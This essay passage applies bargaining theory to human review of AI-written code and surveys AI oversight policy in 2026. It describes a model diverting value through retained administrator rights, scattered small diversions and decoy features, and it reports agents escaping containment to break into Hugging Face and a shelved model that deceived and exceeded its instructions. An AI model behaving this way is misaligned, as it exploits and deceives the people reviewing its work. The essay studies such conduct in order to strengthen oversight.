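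At such prices, a team could run the fallback on every job alongside the AI instead of waiting for a rejection. Suppose this costs 1 per job and removes the switching cost of 5, because the replacement is ready when the AI's code arrives. With F = 85, r rises from 80 to 85. The extra 5 helps only if the AI diverts, so running both is worthwhile if p is above 20%. The larger expense is probably the staff time needed to connect the second model to the company's systems and test its work, which benchmark prices don't include.

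### Open weights and trust

Once a team has downloaded a model, the supplier can't change it, raise its price or retire it, and outside researchers can study it without asking permission. Test results also stay valid for longer, because the file stays the same. If a team asks an open model for 20 versions of the migration and none keeps the administrator rights, it can still rely on that finding next month, whereas a supplier may have updated a hosted model by then.

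Nobody can read a model's aims from its billions of weights. The training data would help people trace a habit to its source, but developers seldom publish enough about it. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI asks for. The developer of an open model may also have trained it on the leading model's output, so the fallback could have picked up the habits the team wants to avoid. The team would need other evidence that it can trust the fallback, such as good results on the team's past jobs and checks by people who have no stake in the model.

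### When the reviewer can make counter-offers

If a reviewer can make counter-offers, a fallback matters only if it is worth more than the reviewer would get by bargaining. Economists call this the outside-option principle. Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton tested it in a 1989 experiment in which one player could stop bargaining and take a fixed sum. The results fitted the principle better than the rival prediction that each side gets its fallback plus half of whatever remains.

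Suppose bargaining over V = 100 would give the team about 50. A team that can make counter-offers then gets the larger of 50 and r, while a team that can only veto gets r.

| Effective reversion point r | Team's payoff with counter-offers | Team's payoff under a pure veto |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 20 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 80 | 80 | 80 |

A team that can bargain gains nothing when r rises from 20 to 50. It can get 50 by staying, so a threat to leave for 40, say, isn't credible. When r rises from 50 to 80, either team gains 30.

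How good a fallback must be to improve the reviewer's result depends on the reviewer's patience. The impatient reviewer in the earlier bargaining example could expect only about 8, so nearly any working fallback would help. A fallback that keeps producing value during the negotiation also affects the outcome differently from one the team can use only by leaving. If the old database stays in service and would be worth 40 to the team for as long as no agreement is reached, two patient sides split the remaining 60 equally and the team gets 70. This is another reason to leave an existing system running.

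### Deciding whether to use the AI at all

A team can also decide, before any code exists, how far to rely on the AI. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) models this decision for a designer who sets an AI's limits without knowing whether it is misaligned. In the main example, a medical treatment is worth 1 to a patient it helps and −1 to a patient it harms. The designer knows what share of each group of patients would benefit, but not which ones. Without the AI, the designer treats everyone in a group if more than half would benefit and nobody otherwise. Fudenberg and Liang call this the distrust point.

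The designer can instead fix how many patients to treat and let the AI choose them. In a group where half would benefit, acting without the AI is worth 0. An AI with full information that chooses half of the patients can raise this to 0.5 per patient by picking those who would benefit, or lower it to −0.5 by picking those who would be harmed. In a group where 90% would benefit, treating everyone is already worth 0.8. An AI that chooses nine patients in ten can raise this to 0.9 or lower it to 0.7.

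The designer can also limit what the AI learns about each patient, which reduces both the possible gain and harm. Fudenberg and Liang prove that a cautious designer relies on the AI only for groups near the 50% mark, where decisions made without it are furthest from ideal. A designer who accepts more risk also relies on it for groups with more predictable outcomes.

In Fudenberg and Liang's model, the AI acts without case-by-case review, so there is no veto. A veto limits how bad the worst case can be, at least for losses the reviewer can see. Their designer weighs the best case against the worst, and the migration team could do the same. Let w be the weight on the worst case. Without a prepared fallback, using the AI is worth 100 at best and 50 at worst, while writing the code by hand from the start is worth 70. The team should use the AI if 100 − 50w is more than 70, or w is below 0.6.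 With the fallback, the worst case is worth 80 and using the fallback from the start is worth 85, so the team should use the AI if w is below 0.75. The fallback makes it reasonable for a more cautious team to use the AI, even though the AI is no more trustworthy.

Hidden faults reverse this. If the worst case is an unnoticed fault that leaves the team with −100, the fallback doesn't improve that outcome, but it does make doing without the AI a better option. With the fallback, the team should therefore use the AI only if w is below 0.075, compared with 0.15 without it.

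### Exit strategies in European financial law

Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to have exit strategies for outside IT services that support critical or important functions. A firm must be able to leave a supplier without disrupting its business, breaking regulatory requirements or harming its service to clients. It has to identify alternatives and plan how to move the service and its data to another supplier or in-house. It must document these plans, test them sufficiently and review them periodically. Its contracts for these services must require the old supplier to keep providing the service during a transition period.

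An AI model that a bank uses through a supplier's online service would normally fall under these rules if it supports such a function. Several of the rules serve the same purpose as a good fallback. Testing shows whether the alternative works, documentation lets people know it exists, and the transition period makes it easier to leave the supplier. The rules might also offset some of the leverage a supplier gains each time a customer builds another system on its services.

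The Act mainly addresses suppliers that fail, decline in quality or lose the contract. It does not require the alternative to be free of the first model's errors or habits, so a bank could name a rival's model that repeats most of them. Its exit plans are also for leaving a supplier, which may take months, while a reviewer has to decide about one piece of work at a time. A bank with a well-tested six-month plan for replacing its AI supplier could still have r = 50 on the Thursday before its database contract ends.

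## Accepting delay and fixing the grounds for rejection in advance

A team without a second source of code can still improve its position by making a late migration less harmful. Suppose 12 of the 20 units of rejection cost come from postponing the launch. If the team schedules the launch for three weeks after the migration, rejecting the code on Thursday no longer postpones the launch. The rejection cost falls to 8, r rises from 50 to 62, and the most the AI can divert falls from 50 to 38.

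On every job, this slack makes the team launch later than it could have. If there is a 10% chance that the AI would divert as much as it can, the slack is worth 1.2 per job as protection against diversion. It also saves 12 whenever the code doesn't work and the engineers have to write their own. A 15% chance of that brings the slack's total value to 3 per job. The benefit disappears if a manager gives the AI the three weeks as extra writing time, because a rejection would then postpone the launch again.

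Resolving to put up with a delay is different from making the delay less harmful. A team with no slack could announce that it will refuse any code that leaves it with less than 62, and an AI that believed this would divert 38, just as if the slack existed. But if the AI delivered code that left the team with 55, a team with slack would rather reject it, because rejecting is worth 62, while a team without slack would rather accept it despite the announcement, because rejecting is worth only 50.

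### Binding oneself to refuse

Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a bargainer can gain by giving up the freedom to back down. In one example, a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now leave him worse off than not buying, so a seller who knows about the bet does best to accept $16,000.

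A migration team that had bound itself to reject any diversion above 10 would be in the buyer's position. The AI would get 10 if it complied and nothing if it tried to divert more. If it preferred 10 to a rejection, it would offer code that left the team with 90.

Without something like the bet, the rule fails on Thursday. If the AI ignores it and delivers code that leaves the team with 60, refusing would leave the team with 50. The team has every reason to make an exception, and an AI that foresees the exception has no reason to comply. To hold the AI to a diversion of t, breaking the rule has to cost the team at least

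V − r − t.

With V = 100 and t = 10, the necessary penalty depends on the team's position:

| Team's position | r | Most the AI can divert without a rule | Penalty needed to hold it to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preparation | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| Slack in the schedule | 62 | 38 | 28 |
| Rehearsed fallback | 80 | 20 | 10 |

A strict rule is therefore easiest to keep for a team that needs it least. The unprepared team would need to face a $40,000 penalty to keep its rule, and few organisations impose a penalty that large on themselves for merging code their engineers think is worth merging.

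A binding rule also hurts the team if the AI can't respond to it. Suppose training has given the AI a fixed habit that lowers the code's value to 60 whatever the team announces. The habit works much like a commitment that the AI made before the team made its own. The rule makes the team reject this code and end up with 50, 10 less than if it had accepted. If the AI does adjust, the rule gains the team 40, so the rule is worth having on average when the chance that the AI adjusts is above 20%.

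The team also has to give the AI the rule before the AI writes the code. It can easily do this by putting the grounds for rejection in the original request, which reveals less about the team's position than mentioning the end of the database contract would.

### Fixed tests

A team can leave part of the decision to a test that it can't easily switch off. For example, the system that merges code could block any program that still has administrator rights after the night of the migration, and only someone outside the team could lift the block. If any engineer can override the block with a click, breaking the rule is so easy that the test doesn't constrain the team.

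OpenAI uses a test of this kind on its models. Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, writes in *The AI policy window is open* that its GPT-6 Astra model had to pass an alignment evaluation before broader use inside the company. OpenAI's safety overview of the model calls the process "blocking".

Tests fixed in advance also reject some good work. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems for comparing coding models, counts a solution as correct only if it passes tests written beforehand. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that at least 59.4% of the 138 problems it had audited had flawed tests that rejected working solutions. That share is high partly because OpenAI chose problems that models often failed. Suppose a more careful test wrongly rejects 5% of honest migration code, each time leaving the team with 50 instead of 100. The rule gains the team 40 when an AI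 that would otherwise take 50 complies, so it is worth having if the chance of facing such an AI is above about 6%.

No test measures diversion itself. An AI that is tested for administrator rights can still divert value in some other form, so even a test the team writes itself limits one kind of diversion but may not reduce the total.

### A reputation for refusing

Someone who repeatedly reviews the same proposer's work has a reason to refuse an offer that is worth accepting today. If the migration team turns down code worth 60, it loses 10 now but gains 40 on every later job for which the AI believes the team will follow the rule. Schelling observed that an insurance company can threaten to sue over a car accident more credibly than a private driver can, because it has future accidents to think about.

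Linus Torvalds, who leads development of the Linux kernel, has this kind of reputation. He takes new features only in the two weeks after each release, and late ones are supposed to wait roughly two months for the next window. In June 2025 Kent Overstreet, the developer of the bcachefs file system, submitted a recovery feature after the window had closed, arguing that users needed it to rescue their data. Torvalds merged it but said they would probably part ways, and he removed bcachefs from the kernel that autumn.

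Torvalds accepted the late feature because it was worth having, then enforced the rule by refusing the proposer's later work. This mostly hurt bcachefs users, who then had to install it separately. The dispute also went back further than this one feature, so it isn't a clear example of how such a rule works.

Building a reputation for refusing work is harder with a language model because it starts each session without a record of earlier refusals. If the supplier trains on customers' decisions, later versions may learn from them, but one team's refusals would be a tiny part of the data. A large customer that tells the supplier why it rejects work has a better chance of changing what the next version produces.

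### An approver who does not bear the delay

Schelling also discussed bargaining through an agent who has his own incentives. The security officer in the earlier example loses nothing if the migration code is late. If the officer otherwise values the code as the team does, the officer's effective reversion point is 70, so the AI can divert only 30. The officer prefers to reject anything worse, so no penalty is needed to enforce this limit. The arrangement works only if the team's manager cannot overrule the officer on Thursday.

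The US Food and Drug Administration decides whether companies may sell new drugs, and earns nothing from the sales. In 1960 its reviewer Frances Kelsey refused to approve thalidomide without better evidence that it was safe, and she held out for more than a year while the manufacturer pressed for a decision. The drug turned out to have caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries.

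In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs reaching the American market each year had fallen by more than half since Congress tightened the rules for them in 1962. He argued that patients had lost more from missing good drugs than they had gained from avoiding useless ones. Other researchers attribute part of the fall to a shortage of promising discoveries. An approver who gets the blame for a harmful drug but no credit for a helpful one has a reason to refuse too much, and the security officer would be in a similar position. If the code were worth 60, the officer would refuse it and leave the organisation with 50.

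Governments have begun to take this role for AI models. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI, for security reasons, to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and let the government approve access one customer at a time, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). Harmless customers would have had to wait along with any dangerous ones.

A separate approver also has to receive the decision in time, because an approver who hears about a choice afterwards can't refuse it. OpenAI's nonprofit parent kept control over safety and security when the company restructured. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing regained access to the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, argues that the nonprofit must answer for how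 OpenAI handled this. It says employees made many of the decisions along the way, including how to supervise the models and how quickly to resume testing them.

### Reviewing the plan first

Rejecting an AI's work does the least harm before anyone has built anything, which may be one reason users reject 39% of Claude's plans but hardly any of its later requests for permission. If the migration team sees a plan three weeks before the deadline and rejects it, its engineers can still do the work in time, so the plan can divert at most 30.

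On Thursday r is 50 again, and the AI can use the extra 20 on anything the plan left open. For example, a plan might specify which tables to move and in what order but leave out permissions. If the team expects to lose another 20 this way, it should approve only a plan that would leave it with at least 90. If the plan settles the permissions and a test checks the finished code against the plan, the team risks losing less on Thursday.

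The team can also ask for the work in parts that are each usable without the next. Reviewing each part as it arrives limits how much depends on any one decision, though the AI's leverage still grows as the engineers move to other projects and the time left for a replacement shrinks. Early review cannot catch a fault that first appears in the code.

### Editing and accepting in part

A reviewer who makes the last edit never loses more to a single diversion than the work of removing it would cost.

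The AI can avoid this limit by spreading what it takes across several parts of the code. Suppose it inserts five separate diversions worth 10 each, and removing each one would take work worth 12. No single edit is worthwhile, so the team accepts all five and loses 50. The right to edit also doesn't reduce the AI's advantage if the useful code won't run without the part the team dislikes, or if the AI rewrites the file after the team edits it.

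Edits can also look more effective than they are. An AI that expects the team to delete something could add an unnecessary feature that takes a minute to remove. The team would delete it and appear to have corrected the program, but the diversion the AI wanted would remain. The team can better measure the effect of its edits by comparing what remains after them with what it would have accepted if it had been unable to edit.

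Partial acceptance helps most when the team separates the parts in its original request. The team could require the code that moves the records and the code that sets permissions to be in separate files, and have its own engineers write the permissions code. This adds some time to every job, but it gives the AI less leverage on Thursday.

### Delay when rivals do not wait

An AI developer often reviews its own model's work while competing with other developers, so waiting can add a race loss to its rejection cost. A rule that delays every competitor equally removes that loss. In the earlier example, the rule would remove the race loss of 10 but not the other 20, because the database contract would still end on Friday.

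The argument for acting alone is that a developer can start at once, without a law or an agreement with competitors, and that its rivals may follow. Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development* reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff in September 2026 that the company might slow its most advanced work and hoped others would do the same. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026), he also said that the shift towards safety would have a cost but would be worth it to keep up confidence in American companies. If customers and regulators reward caution, the trust a developer gains partly makes up for the ground it loses to rivals.

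After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks while it strengthened isolation and monitoring. A pause that short probably does little harm to a leading developer's competitive position, so it is weak evidence that OpenAI would accept a six-month delay, or that a company in third place would accept any delay.

In November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared safety standards for developers. It argues that a laboratory that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors, and says OpenAI's own pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to the summary in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate. The proposal doesn't specify the first threshold or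 the evidence needed to pass it.

Shared delay has other difficulties. Free Press Journal notes that an agreement between companies could face antitrust challenges, since competition law restricts what rivals may agree not to do. Developers outside the agreement would keep going, and those inside could still lose the race to them. A shared delay may also benefit whichever company is ahead when it begins. A law avoids the antitrust problem and, unlike a voluntary pause, can make a refusal binding, so that a developer facing a tempting model can't quietly make an exception.

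### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked without checking back. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, adds that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour.

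OpenAI rejected GPT-6.1 Astra itself, not a piece of the model's output, and nothing in these reports suggests that the model had used the planned launch as leverage. The decision shows that a company under competitive pressure will sometimes refuse a product it wants, but not how often its engineers refuse useful work from a model they already use.

OpenAI gave up a better product when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, writes that people had expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks without human help. But GPT-6 Astra had come out earlier in September, so OpenAI had a new and capable model to sell in the meantime. In the terms of the migration example, F was high. The wait was also short, because OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A developer whose newest product was a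 year old would have found the same decision much harder.

### Proposals before Congress

By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had made three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them.

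Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. The drug agency's history illustrates the benefits of having a separate approver and the risk that it will refuse too often. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Both bills would rely on independent organisations to check the models.

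The SAFE AI Act, from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before both internal and external use. It is the only one of the three that deals directly with the pace of development, since the regulator could require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. If the limits were equally strict for every developer, each would lose less ground to competitors by waiting, but some of that loss would remain if the limits differed between companies.

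The draft would also let the regulator require specified levels of "meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues think could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. This provision is the closest to the review of outputs, because it would cover how people supervise a model's work as well as whether a company may release the model. A required reviewer could still, like the migration team, have the right to refuse but no workable alternative.

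In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the sponsors describe the halting power as targeted at models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". That power would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months. Until then, a developer that waited while its rivals continued would be the only one to lose ground in the race, unless the companies had reached some agreement themselves.
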